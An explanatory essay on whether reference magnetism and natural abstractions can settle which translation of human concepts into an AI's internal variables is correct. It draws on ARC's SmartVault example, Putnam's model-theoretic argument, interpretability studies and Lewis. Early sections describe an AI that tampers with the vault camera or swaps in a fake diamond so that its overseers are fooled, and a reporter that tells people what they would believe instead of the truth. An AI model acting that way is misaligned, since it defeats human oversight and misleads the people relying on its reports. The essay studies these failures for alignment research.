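# Reference magnetism and natural abstractions as tie-breakers for translating human concepts into machine models

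## Human concepts, machine variables and the need to choose between translations

People describe the world with concepts such as "diamond", "chair" and "temperature". An artificial intelligence (AI) trained to predict the world well learns whatever internal variables help it predict. These variables have no English labels and need not match any human concept. Asking the AI a question in English and relying on the answer therefore requires a translation, a rule that assigns each human concept a function of the machine's variables. People can test a translation only on cases they can judge for themselves, and many different translations may pass every such test.

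Two ideas suggest that the structure of the world could serve as a tie-breaker among translations that fit the human evidence equally well. The philosopher David Lewis proposed in the 1980s that, other things equal, a word refers to the most natural candidate, where a natural property is one that marks a real division in the world. Philosophers call this view reference magnetism. In AI research, the natural abstraction hypothesis is that many different learners in the same world, including humans, come to use about the same high-level concepts.

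### The diamond in the vault

In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, published *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which contains the example that later work keeps returning to. In its announcement, ARC described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The example is a building called the SmartVault, which holds a diamond and many sensors and actuators. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot work out how to run the actuators, so an AI runs them. The AI is built around a predictor, a model that takes a stretch of video and a proposed sequence of actions and outputs what the camera will show next. People judge some of the predicted videos, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and a search procedure looks for actions whose predicted video people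 would like.

Choosing plans by how the video looks protects the diamond while the actions are simple. Once the search includes plans too complex for people to follow, it may select one that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera, since the video would look just as good. The owner could add cameras that watch one another. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but do not want to depend on it, partly because the owner would have to keep buying sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

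Their alternative starts from the predictor. If it correctly predicts that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft, its internal computation must contain some trace of the theft and the tampering. They propose to attach a reporter, another output that uses the same internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

To work out what a reporter might learn, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" supposes that the predictor does inference in a Bayes net, a diagram of variables in which an arrow from A to B means that the probabilities of B depend on A. The predictor observes the video and the actions. Its other variables are latent variables, or latents, which are quantities, such as the voltage on a wire, that a model does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. An agent's ontology is the set of variables and categories in which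 it models the world. The report treats the owner's ontology as a second Bayes net, which might include a variable for where the diamond is, with values like "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might instead have one variable for each point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. The right translation is then easy to write down, since it only has to find the diamond among the points and set the owner's variable to match.

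A direct translator is a reporter that answers from what the predictor represents as true. A human simulator takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer. If the diamond is gone but the video still shows it in place, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

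### Why the cases people can check do not separate the reporters

Let *o* be the video and the actions, *z* the predictor's latents, *t*(*z*) the direct translator's answer, and *h*(*o*) the answer a person would give after seeing *o*. Trainers can score a reporter only against labels that people supply, so they pick situations in which people can be sure, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and tampers only in obvious ways. If people get all of these right, then *t*(*z*) = *h*(*o*) in every training case, and the direct translator and the human simulator have exactly the same loss (the penalty that training minimizes). The direct translator can be more accurate than the simulator only where *h*(*o*) is false, and there the label would be false too. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes two worlds with identical video. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other someone has hacked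 the camera and stolen it. The human simulator must give the same answer in both worlds because it uses only the observations.

Mistakes in the labels would favor the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes. Christiano and colleagues mostly leave them aside, since perfect labels would still produce a tie.

Better labels can rule out some reporters that imitate humans, but not all of them. Suppose a trusted person runs the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the result truthfully. A reporter that imitates an ordinary observer would fail to match these labels. But the operator built the trick out of human ideas, so a reporter that reasons as well as possible within the human ontology can still match every label. AI assistants that extend human science would let people label more complex cases, but there would still be a limit. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives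 the example of a superhuman plan just beyond that limit, which corrupts the camera's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that no person knows.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They assume that the evaluator rewards whatever matches its own best guess, never errs in training, and would err in at least one situation outside training. A training method that is indifferent between equally capable agents may then produce a simulator of the evaluator instead of an honest agent. If the evaluator instead makes learnable mistakes during training, every fully capable agent is a simulator. The first result does not estimate how often a simulator would emerge, and it does not apply to methods with a built-in preference among agents that score equally well. A tie-breaker is such a preference, though it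 helps only if it favors honesty.

People who train models still use the pair of reporters. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026) uses the pair to explain why a language model might not report what it represents. The paper's remedy is to condition the model on a range of levels of oversight, in the hope that it will act in deployment as it would under an ideal evaluator.

### How the two ontologies can differ

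Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the agent share one set of variables, and the tie between reporters still arises. An ontology mismatch, in which the machine's variables do not correspond simply to human concepts, is a further problem. Christiano and colleagues describe several kinds of mismatch.

In the stock example, the AI uses a deeper physics than people do. People think in terms of rigid bodies and fluids while the AI models atoms, or people use the standard model of particle physics while the AI models strings. A toy version uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. The imaginary humans see only the total number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block, and they infer "objects" from how these totals change, such as a type of size five that moves diagonally. Each type of object is in fact an exact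 pattern of cells, so the right translation looks up the pattern and checks whether the cells form it, whereas a human simulator would still guess from the totals.

Christiano and colleagues found this kind of mismatch useful for building examples but did not think it very likely in practice. They also expected it to be the easier kind to handle, because scientists who track how new structures implement old ones might well keep pace with the machine, and the correct translation should be relatively easy to pick out.

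An AI might also use higher-level abstractions than humans do. Their example is a system that makes long-range forecasts from alien principles about memes and sociology, with no variable for what any individual wants or believes. It could still forecast what individuals will say, which is most of what a human simulator needs. They don't estimate how likely this case is.

They worried by far the most about a "messy" mismatch, one that nobody could cleanly describe as higher-level or lower-level than the human picture, or even as made of abstractions. They had trouble saying what it would look like, but suggested that rules for how to think might be tangled up with beliefs about particular things, or that the system might reason straight from a mass of correlations with no hierarchy. They pointed to the large language models of the time, in which researchers could recognize some structures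 but a great deal remained opaque. They thought such models might use mostly human concepts, or might do part of their processing in an alien way that has no short explanation, and they did not claim to know which.

More recently, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) studied a milder gap in *Concept frustration*. They compared human concepts with the internal representations of foundation models, which are large general-purpose models, and looked for cases where a concept missing from the human list relates the listed concepts in ways the list cannot accommodate. They found such cases in real language and vision tasks. When they added the missing concept to an interpretable model, its representations aligned better with the foundation model's. One missing concept is a much smaller mismatch than the messy case, but researchers can measure it.

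Even a simple mismatch between human concepts and an AI's model can leave doubt about which translation is right. If an AI that models the world as constantly changing fields is asked whether this is the chair someone sat on a minute ago, it should answer yes, unless somebody has secretly replaced the chair with a lookalike. The right answer is less clear when people blame the flu on miasma, or bad air, and the AI models viruses. If ten guests fall ill with flu after a party, Christiano and colleagues would like the reporter to answer that miasma was present, because something real produces the pattern that the word "miasma" exists to explain. They would not want that answer if someone had poisoned the guests. They consider the miasma case too fuzzy to count against any method, and they consider only questions with unambiguous answers.

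### Entropy and independence

A translation needs the machine's variables to determine the value of the human concept, and information theory measures how far they do using entropy, which is uncertainty in bits. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random, one that lands heads 90 percent of the time and one that lands heads 10 percent of the time, and flips it repeatedly. Before any flip, the identity of the coin has an entropy of 1 bit. After one flip about 0.47 bits remain, and after a thousand flips practically none. If the entropy of A given B is zero, B determines A, so A is a function of B. The flips are also conditionally independent given the coin's bias. If you don't know which coin was picked, heads on one flip raises the chance of heads on the next from 50 to 82 percent, but once you know, the chance stays at 90 or 10 percent whatever the other flip showed. The bias is a latent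 that accounts for everything the flips have in common. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, use both ideas to ask when one agent can be certain that its latents are functions of another agent's. The agent knows only that the two make the same predictions about some observations and that each one's latents explain the dependence among those observations.

### What makes a translation correct and what helps to find it

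Even when a translation exists, it may not be the only one. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) gives an example in which a model's concepts carry the Latin names for "one" and "nothing". A translation into English can be sound and still pair each name with the opposite digit. The paper's solution is to match the concepts against English ones and swap the labels. That works when the English labels are available, but in the vault they are unavailable where the owner most needs them. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that whole languages also have rival translations of this sort.

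Christiano and colleagues concede that they cannot specify precisely what the translating functions should do, or explain why anyone should expect such functions to exist. Their intuition is that the predictor's variables and the owner's concepts both correspond to reality, and that the right translation joins these two correspondences. The LessWrong essay *core assumptions of elk* argues that this assumes "diamond" is a natural abstraction for both the owner and the predictor. Without that assumption, according to the essay, the problem has no solution, because nothing a person would find natural separates the direct translator from the human simulator. The essay also gives a reason for doubt, with an example in which two ontologies share a referent but little else. One person could follow the footballer Lionel Messi with a GPS device and another through news on the internet. The GPS method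 relies on the fact that he moves continuously, while the news method relies on facts about his tournaments and private life.

Suppose several translations agree with every answer people have given. Could facts about which properties are natural make one of them correct? Could such facts make the correct one easy to find? These are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse.

Whether a translation is correct depends on what meaning consists in. Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, imagines someone who knows every physical fact about a man named Karl and must derive from them what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis asks "how do the facts determine these facts?" The all-knowing interpreter is a way to dramatize this question, and Lewis is explicit that he is not describing a real-life task of finding things out. Finding a translation is a practical problem that depends on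 how much time, data and computing power a developer has. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, takes Lewis's project as a model for interpreting AI systems and sets the field the practical challenge of building a system for "thought logging", which would keep a running record of an AI system's most relevant beliefs, goals and other attitudes.

An answer to either question can leave the other open. Even if naturalness does make "diamond" refer to diamonds, a developer may still be unable to tell which of a billion internal variables track them. And if predictors usually happen to have a compact variable for diamonds, looking for compact variables is a good way to search, even if compactness plays no part in what the word means. If the search returned a variable for "diamond or convincing fake", the owner would conclude that the search had gone wrong,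 not that "diamond" had always covered fakes.

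## Why matching human answers leaves many translations standing

The owner of the vault can test a translation only against people's answers. Around 1980 Hilary Putnam argued that such answers could never settle what words refer to, even if they covered every sentence in the language. Philosophers call this the model-theoretic argument because, in logic, a model of some sentences is an assignment of objects and properties to words that makes all of them true.

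### Putnam's argument

The argument works against the view that a word refers to whatever fits its users' beliefs. On this view, "electron" refers to whatever plays the role that physics gives to electrons. Chalmers, in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, follows Lewis in using "global descriptivism" for the version that covers every word except logical ones such as "and" and "every".

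On this view, words get their reference from the list of all the sentences that speakers accept. The sentences about diamonds contain words like "carbon" and "hard", but those words also get their reference from the list, so no word has a meaning to start from. The list requires only that some objects and properties exist in a certain pattern. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard logic of "not", "and" and "every", has a model, which may consist of numbers. If the world contains as many things as the model does, one can pair each number with a different thing in the world and let each word apply to the things paired with the numbers it applies to in the model. Every sentence on the list is then true of the world, whatever else the world is like. Chalmers connects this with an older difficulty, Newman's problem,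 and adds that the list will be true under innumerable different assignments of words to things.

A small example shows how the assignments multiply. It has three objects, 1, 2 and 3, named a, b and c in that order. "Diamond" applies only to object 1, and "in the vault" applies only to objects 1 and 2. So "a is a diamond" is true, "c is in the vault" is false, and "every diamond is in the vault" is true.

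We can now reinterpret the words by replacing object 1 with 2, 2 with 3 and 3 with 1. The name a now refers to object 2, b to object 3 and c to object 1. "Diamond" applies to object 2, and "in the vault" applies to objects 2 and 3. "a is a diamond" is still true, because a names object 2 and "diamond" applies to it. "c is in the vault" is still false, because c names object 1 and "in the vault" no longer applies to it. "Every diamond is in the vault" is still true, because "in the vault" applies to object 2, the only object that "diamond" applies to.

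Any rearrangement works if the names and the predicates move together. Write π for the rearrangement. An object *x* belongs to a set *S* exactly when π(*x*) belongs to π(*S*), so every simple sentence keeps its truth value. "And", "or" and "not" depend only on the truth values of the parts. "Every" and "some" range over the same three objects before and after. It follows that no sentence, however long, changes its truth value. Three objects have six arrangements, which give six interpretations:

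| Name a | Name b | Name c | "Diamond" applies to | "In the vault" applies to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2, 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1, 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1, 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2, 3 |

If speakers also accept that a, b and c are three different things, only these six interpretations over the three objects fit. With ten objects, 3,628,800 would fit.

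Evidence from other situations doesn't rule out the shifted interpretation. Suppose a thief takes object 1, so that "in the vault" applies only to object 2. Under the one-place shift, it applies only to object 3, so "a is in the vault" is false under both interpretations. The shifted predicate stands for a strange property, which object 2 has exactly when object 1 is in the vault, but the shifted interpretation fits every answer in every situation.

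W. V. O. Quine made a related point in 1960 with an imaginary linguist who hears people call out "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. "Rabbit" is the obvious translation, but "undetached rabbit parts" would fit everything the speakers do just as well. These translations divide the world differently, so the example is closer to the case of an AI whose variables are not human ones.

### From shifted words to wrong answers

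Putnam's shifted interpretations would not harm the vault owner. Every sentence keeps its truth value, so a reporter that used one of them would answer every question correctly. The danger is a translation that shifts only some of the words. If "a" refers to object 2 while "in the vault" keeps its ordinary sense, then "a is in the vault" is true before the theft, as it should be, but also true afterwards, when the diamond is gone. Someone who checked only cases from before the theft would find nothing wrong.

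A learned reporter has this sort of freedom on a much larger scale. Suppose the predictor's state consists of ten yes/no variables, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. A reporter for the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" is a rule that gives yes or no for each state. If people label 100 states, each of the other 924 can still get either answer, so 2⁹²⁴ rules, or about 10²⁷⁸, agree with every label. For any one unlabeled state, half of these rules give yes. Each new label halves the number of remaining rules, but even with only one state unlabeled, two rules remain, and they disagree about that state.

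This count treats all rules alike, but in real training some rules are much easier to learn than others. At the other extreme, if reporters could only copy one of the ten variables or its opposite, there would be 20 of them, and 100 varied labels would usually leave just one. But suppose one variable records whether the diamond is in place and another records whether the camera shows it. The two variables agree in 512 of the 1,024 states. If people can judge only those states, both copying rules will still fit even if they label all 512. Limiting the reporter to simple rules removes nearly every rival, but not the one that reports what the camera shows.

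### Reporters that reinterpret the predictor

One writer on AI alignment has applied the model-theoretic argument to ARC's problem. The writer treats people's answers as a set of sentences and the predictor's network as the objects those sentences are about. A translator is then a dictionary that pairs each word with something in the network, and training searches for a dictionary that makes people's answers true.

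Even if the reporter is honest, in the sense that it never tampers with the truth value the network gives a sentence under the dictionary, the dictionary itself can vary. Training could pair "diamond" with the network's representation of eggs if that made the answers true. In ordinary translation, the examples pair phrases from both languages, so both languages constrain the result, but here all the feedback comes from people. Mistakes in people's answers would favor a scrambled dictionary, just as they favor the human simulator.

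The writer accepts that more data and a penalty on complexity would eliminate many scrambled dictionaries, because accidental correlations eventually break and few things in nature have exactly the same structure. Some bad reporters would survive, though. If the predictor contains a model of human reasoning, the dictionary can pair questions about the diamond with the predictor's own forecast of what people will conclude, which makes the reporter a human simulator. A more general case is what the writer calls a "Gödelizer", which works out what a person would answer and then constructs an interpretation of the network under which that answer is true. Logicians already have algorithms that build models for given sets of sentences, and a large network has plenty of material for building them. A Gödelizer can use a different dictionary for each question.

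This argument assumes that the network settles each sentence as true or false, an idealization the writer thinks is harmless, and that people's answers are the only feedback. A more doubtful assumption is that training would arrive at a Gödelizer. A basic Gödelizer does everything a human simulator does and also constructs an interpretation, so a penalty on computation should favor the simulator. The writer admits that the example looks contrived but suggests that a reporter might learn to construct interpretations without simulating anyone first, though nobody has shown this. One could also require a single dictionary for all questions, but the writer expects that to be hard to enforce.

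Even if training never produces a Gödelizer, the example shows that the reporter's answers must be true of the network under the *intended* interpretation, not just under some interpretation. Given a network with enough parts, any consistent set of answers is true under some interpretation. The writer proposes training the reporter on the work of experts in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to find the algorithms inside neural networks, so that it learns to attend to the network's actual structure. The writer concedes that the reporter would also copy the experts' systematic errors. The proposal also depends on the experts' methods leading to one interpretation.

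### Many explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using networks small enough for a computer to enumerate the candidate explanations. They define an explanation as an algorithm together with the place in the network where it runs.

Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They used the two common search methods. One first finds a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behavior by itself, and then interprets each of its neurons as a logic gate. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, for a total of 45,543.

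The other method starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for neurons that correspond to its intermediate variables. To test a match, researchers overwrite those neurons with the values they would have on a different input. The network's output should then change exactly as the algorithm's output does when they overwrite the corresponding variable. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and found 159 ways of placing them in the network that passed this test perfectly, with at least one for each algorithm.

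As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the method that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the method that starts with algorithms. The counts for the circuit method are too low because the search left out the larger circuits. No network had exactly one interpretation of a circuit, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one placement of an algorithm.

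These are toy networks. Training one network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, which gives some hope that models with many tasks have fewer rival explanations. But a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should have to show why.

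They also consider the pragmatic reply that several explanations are acceptable if each lets people predict and control the network. That may be fine for someone who cares only about the output, but a reporter has to read the intermediate variables, and the explanations conflict about those. In one circuit with 24 interpretations, the same neuron is an "or" gate under one interpretation and a copy of its first input under another. Preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out in their experiments either, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

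### Maps that can fit any algorithm

In that study each variable of the algorithm corresponded to a set of neurons. Researchers often allow more than this. They first transform a layer's activations with an alignment map and then look for the variables in the result. The usual choice is a linear map, in effect a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task can be aligned with any network that meets five conditions:

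- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs never lead to the same internal state, in any layer.
- Every layer has, for each possible output, some state that produces it.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because a layer has uncountably many possible activations, while countably many inputs lead to only countably many states, even after experimenters swap parts of one state into another. The map can therefore encode the whole input in every coordinate. When an experimenter makes a swap, the map sends the result to an unused state that produces the output the algorithm requires. The map carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to supply enough distinct states. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting, and the theorem does not guarantee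 that training could find such a map.

In practice it often could. One of their tasks uses sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and the model should continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order in which the names recur. They fitted nonlinear maps to language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest models learned the task, yet the maps perfectly aligned the algorithm with untrained, randomly initialized models of every size. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that solves the task. But the search for a map failed for one of five further training runs of the largest model, and in a separate task the scores for one algorithm stayed near 50 percent, probably because the map was too small.

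In another experiment, the researchers knew the right answer because they had trained a small network so that its second layer implemented one of two rival algorithms for the same logical function. With linear maps, the built-in algorithm got a perfect score and its rival scored about 75 percent. When they built in the rival instead, the first algorithm scored about 65 percent. With nonlinear maps, the gap almost vanished in both cases, so the test could no longer show which algorithm the network had learned.

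Testing on new data exposed some of the false matches. When the test sentences used names that the researchers had not used to fit the map, no map worked for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. For the trained one, nonlinear maps still worked perfectly and linear maps did reasonably well. New cases can therefore help distinguish real structure from invented structure, but only when their answers are known, and the vault owner has no labels for tampering that nobody can recognize.

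Researchers could allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps tracked the largest model's progress during training more closely than nonlinear maps did. They are somewhat drawn to the view that networks encode concepts linearly, but say they cannot formally justify it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that researchers then knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model encodes nonlinearly, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do have nonlinear encodings.

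Linear maps can also show structure that isn't there. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives conditions under which they combine causally unrelated features into an imitation of the variable a researcher is looking for. In one of its examples, the gender of a sentence's subject appears to control whether the verb is singular or plural. Pure rotations are stricter, but they missed meaningful representations in tasks that needed more flexible maps. Even a map that passes every test may not be the only one, since *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the same pair of low-level and high-level models can have several alignment maps. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even exact agreement under interventions does not determine where in the network each variable is.

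### What a tie-breaker has to do

A tie-breaker has to exclude some translations that fit the human answers. It could restrict the candidate referents, so that "in the vault" cannot refer to a property that object 2 has whenever object 1 is in the vault. It could also restrict the permitted maps, such as to linear ones or ones that copy a single variable. In the example with ten variables, a restriction on maps reduced 2⁹²⁴ rules to two. Choosing between those two requires a further restriction on whether "the diamond is in the vault" can refer to what the camera shows.

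The restriction can't be another sentence that speakers accept. If they add "'diamond' refers only to a natural kind", a rearrangement can reinterpret "refers" and "natural" along with the other words so that the new sentence is true too. Chalmers concludes that some constraints on reference must be external to speakers' theory, meaning that they work because they hold, not because anyone accepts them. Putnam objected that any proposed constraint is "just more theory", and Lewis replied to this objection.

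The same distinction applies to training a reporter. The owner could add the question "Are you reporting what the predictor represents?" and label "yes" as correct. A human simulator would also answer "yes", because a person would expect that answer. A penalty on complicated maps, by contrast, changes which reporters training finds, whether or not any reporter can answer questions about the penalty.

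The owner also needs a reason for the restriction she chooses, and that reason must not come from her labels or expectations. Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, propose a way to check whether a system's symbols mean what people take them to mean. They count the rule for reading meanings off the system's internal states as part of the measuring instrument, not the system, if the auditor supplies it. They also accept that agreement with the auditor's standard may show only that the system conforms to the auditor's assignment of meanings. An owner who restricts the maps until they yield the translation she expected faces the same problem.

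## Lewis's proposal that some referents are more eligible than others

Putnam's argument does not rule out a restriction on reference that holds whether or not speakers accept any sentence about it. Lewis looked for one in the things that words refer to, whereas other philosophers had looked at speakers' beliefs and intentions, or at the causal chains that connect an object with people's use of its name. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis (1983) proposed that some properties are by their nature better suited than others to be referents, and he called this suitability eligibility. Lewis (1984) presented the same idea in *Putnam's Paradox* as a direct reply to Putnam. He credited it to G. H. Merrill, who had recommended it to realists although he was not one himself.

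### Natural properties and how Lewis ranks them

Lewis counts any class of possible things as a property. Being a donkey is the class of all actual and possible donkeys, and a random assortment of objects that no language has a word for is a property too. Any two things therefore share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others. To account for resemblance, Lewis picks out a small minority of properties as natural. Things that share a natural property really are alike in some way, and natural properties are the ones that affect what things cause. He left open what makes them natural. They might correspond to universals, which are entities wholly present in each thing that has them, or the difference between natural and unnatural properties might be a basic fact that has no explanation.

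The perfectly natural properties are at the top of the scale, and Lewis expected physics to discover them. His examples include mass, charge, and the "color" and "flavor" of quarks. Most words stand for something less natural. Lewis ranks the class of silver things above the class of metal things, and the metal things above the green things, but he thinks all three are far more natural than the countless entirely miscellaneous classes. Individual objects differ in the same way. A cat called Bruce is a good candidate for what a name refers to because the density and chemistry of matter change abruptly where he ends, whereas a cat-shaped chunk of the matter a few steps behind him has no such boundary.

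Lewis needed degrees of eligibility because no sharp cutoff between eligible and ineligible referents would work. If only perfectly natural properties could be referents, "cat" would refer to nothing. If every property with a finite definition in terms of perfectly natural ones could be a referent, so many strange properties would qualify that Putnam's problem might return.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* explains that Lewis held one property to be more natural than another if it has a shorter and less complex definition in a formal language whose simple predicates all stand for perfectly natural properties. The language combines these predicates using logical words such as "and", "not" and "every". Cats and puddles need long definitions, but most classes would need far longer ones. Lewis never worked out the measure in detail. In *Lewis on magnetism*, the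 philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz quotes a letter in which Lewis accepts the idea but explains that he had left it out because he had no theory of the simplicity of definitions.

In *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, Williams (2011) gives a toy measure of naturalness that counts the connectives in a property's shortest definition, with fewer connectives meaning a more natural property. He suggests adding up these counts for the referents an interpretation assigns to each word in the vocabulary. The lower the total, the more eligible the interpretation.

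In Lewis's theory, the correct interpretation is the one that best balances eligibility against fit, which is how many of the sentences speakers accept come out true. Lewis thought it was vague how much each should count against the other, so some words would stay somewhat indeterminate. The balance explains why people had words for cats long before they had words for quarks. Quarks are much more natural than cats, but hardly anything that people accept about cats is true of quarks. Putnam's shifted interpretations fit as well as the ordinary one but should have longer definitions, because each definition must also spell out the shift.

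Williams gives an example from physics in which usage leaves a tie. Before the twentieth century, what physicists said about "mass" fitted two quantities equally well: rest mass, and a quantity that also includes kinetic energy. The philosopher Hartry Field concluded that the old word referred to neither one in particular. But physicists now use "mass" for rest mass, which they find more interesting because it does not depend on the frame of reference, and people want to say that Newton was talking about rest mass too. Lewis's theory gives that result if rest mass is the more natural quantity.

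### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for a puzzle about induction. Suppose a thing is grue if someone examines it before 2100 and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. So the word "green" could refer to either property, and everything English speakers have said about examined emeralds would still be true.

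The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody has written out the real definitions. Suppose the shortest definitions of "green" (G) and "blue" (B) each contain 20 connectives, and the shortest definition of "first examined before 2100" (E) contains 30. Grue is then "(G and E) or (B and not E)". This uses each color once and E twice, and adds four connectives, so it contains 20 + 30 + 20 + 30 + 4 = 104. Each interpretation's score is the share of accepted sentences it makes true, minus 0.001 for each connective.

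| Sentences that speakers accept | Score if the word means green | Score if the word means grue |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 about emeralds examined before 2100 | 1 − 0.020 = 0.980 | 1 − 0.104 = 0.896 |
| 800 of these, and 200 that apply the word to blue stones first examined after 2100 | 0.8 − 0.020 = 0.780 | 1 − 0.104 = 0.896 |

In the first row, both candidates fit perfectly, so the one with the shorter definition is the referent. In the second row, speakers have used the word in a way that only grue fits, so grue is the referent despite its longer definition. Lewis wanted both results. He pointed out that "grue" is a word of our language, so an unnatural property can be a referent if speakers do enough to single it out.

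Lewis treated a puzzle of Saul Kripke's in the same way. "Quaddition" gives the same results as addition for small numbers but gives 5 whenever one of the numbers is above some limit. If a person has never worked with numbers that large, nothing they have done shows that they meant to add and not to quadd. Lewis answered that quaddition is less natural because its definition has an extra disjunction, so addition is the default interpretation. A person could decide to quadd, but they would have to say or think something that fits addition badly.

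Whether green has a shorter definition than grue depends on the vocabulary we start with. In a language that has short words for grue and "bleen" (grue with the colors reversed) but not for green, green has the longer definition "(grue and E) or (bleen and not E)". Lewis had met the same difficulty in his account of laws of nature, which he took to be regularities in the simplest and most informative description of the world. Anyone can make a description simple by inventing a predicate F that applies to everything in exactly those worlds where the description is true, and then asserting "everything is F". Lewis therefore required the basic vocabulary to refer only to perfectly natural properties. The measure of eligibility needs the same requirement, so it can favor green over grue only if the world itself determines which properties are basic.

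### Why the constraint is not more theory

Lewis accepted part of Putnam's "just more theory" objection, agreeing that adding a sentence about naturalness to what speakers accept doesn't help, because a shift can reinterpret "natural" too. But his constraint is that the referent itself be natural, which is different from requiring a sentence about naturalness to come out true. Under the one-place shift, "in the vault" stands for an odd property that has a longer definition than the ordinary one, whatever speakers mean by "natural".

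Lewis considered why the distinction might seem suspicious. In a debate, a skeptic can always ask what gives the words "natural" and "referent" their reference. Any answer uses more words, and the skeptic can ask the same question about those. Lewis conceded that the defender cannot win under these rules. But the defender's account may still be correct, and the constraint it describes may give its words definite referents.

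Lewis took more seriously a doubt based on the fact that language is a human convention. He concluded that people still cannot make a theory of reference true by deciding to use words that way, because the decision would be something they say or think, and so more theory. In his view, what people say and think does not even settle *how* their words get their referents. For the same reason, he did not rely on causal chains. He thought causes matter mainly because people think of a thing as, for instance, the source of a name they have heard, so the causal links are already part of what speakers accept.

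Lewis also argued that since our language obviously has a fairly definite interpretation, some constraint beyond fit must exist, whether or not anyone can find it. This is a better argument for some constraint than for naturalness in particular. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Bas van Fraassen (1997) calls the position Lewis needs "anti-nominalism", because it requires that classes be real and that some be arbitrary and others natural. Putnam called talk of elite classes "spooky". Lewis replied that physicists already claim to discover which properties are elite, so anyone who takes physics at face value has accepted the distinction.

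Even if Lewis's reply works, we can still ask why natural properties should be the eligible ones. Williams (2010), in *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference*, imagines a theorist who measures the length of definitions from shifted counterparts of the natural properties. In her theory the shifted referents are the eligible ones, yet every sentence has the same truth conditions (the possible situations in which it is true) as in Lewis's. Drawing on an argument of Field's, Williams answers that if the rest of our theorizing needs only the truth conditions of whole sentences, preferring natural properties is a convention, like driving on the left. Some conventions are still better than others. Having drivers change sides at noon would be complicated and dangerous, and the shifted theory is needlessly complicated too.

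### Whether naturalness applies to words or to thoughts

In both papers, Lewis wrote that it would be better to start with what people believe and want and then move on to language, but that he would discuss the problem on Putnam's terms. His own account of language, which he developed from the late 1960s on, relies on conventions. English speakers try to say "it's raining" only when it is raining and expect one another to do the same, which gives the sentence its truth conditions. These conventions depend on people's beliefs and desires, so something must determine what those are.

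In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis showed that behavior alone does not determine what a person believes and values. Let *C* be the probability the person gives each possible world, and *V* the value they place on it. An interpretation fits if the person always acts in a way that maximizes expected value according to *C* and *V*, given their evidence. Two worlds are equivalent if the person's evidence and behavior are the same in both. Fit then depends only on the total *C* of each group of equivalent worlds and the *C*-weighted average of *V* within the group.

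In two possible worlds, the owner of the vault sees and does exactly the same things, but in one the vault holds a diamond and in the other it holds a fake that nobody ever detects. On the ordinary interpretation, she gives the diamond world a probability of 0.29 and a value of 10, and the fake world a probability of 0.01 and a value of −10. Swapping both numbers between the worlds leaves the total probability at 0.30 and the average value at about 9.3, so the swapped interpretation fits her behavior just as well. On that interpretation, she is nearly sure that the vault holds a fake and is glad of it. To exclude such interpretations, Lewis added principles of charity, which attribute to people the beliefs and desires that would be reasonable for someone with their history. One of these principles is a presumption in favor of natural content, for example that people believe that things are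 green, not that they are grue.

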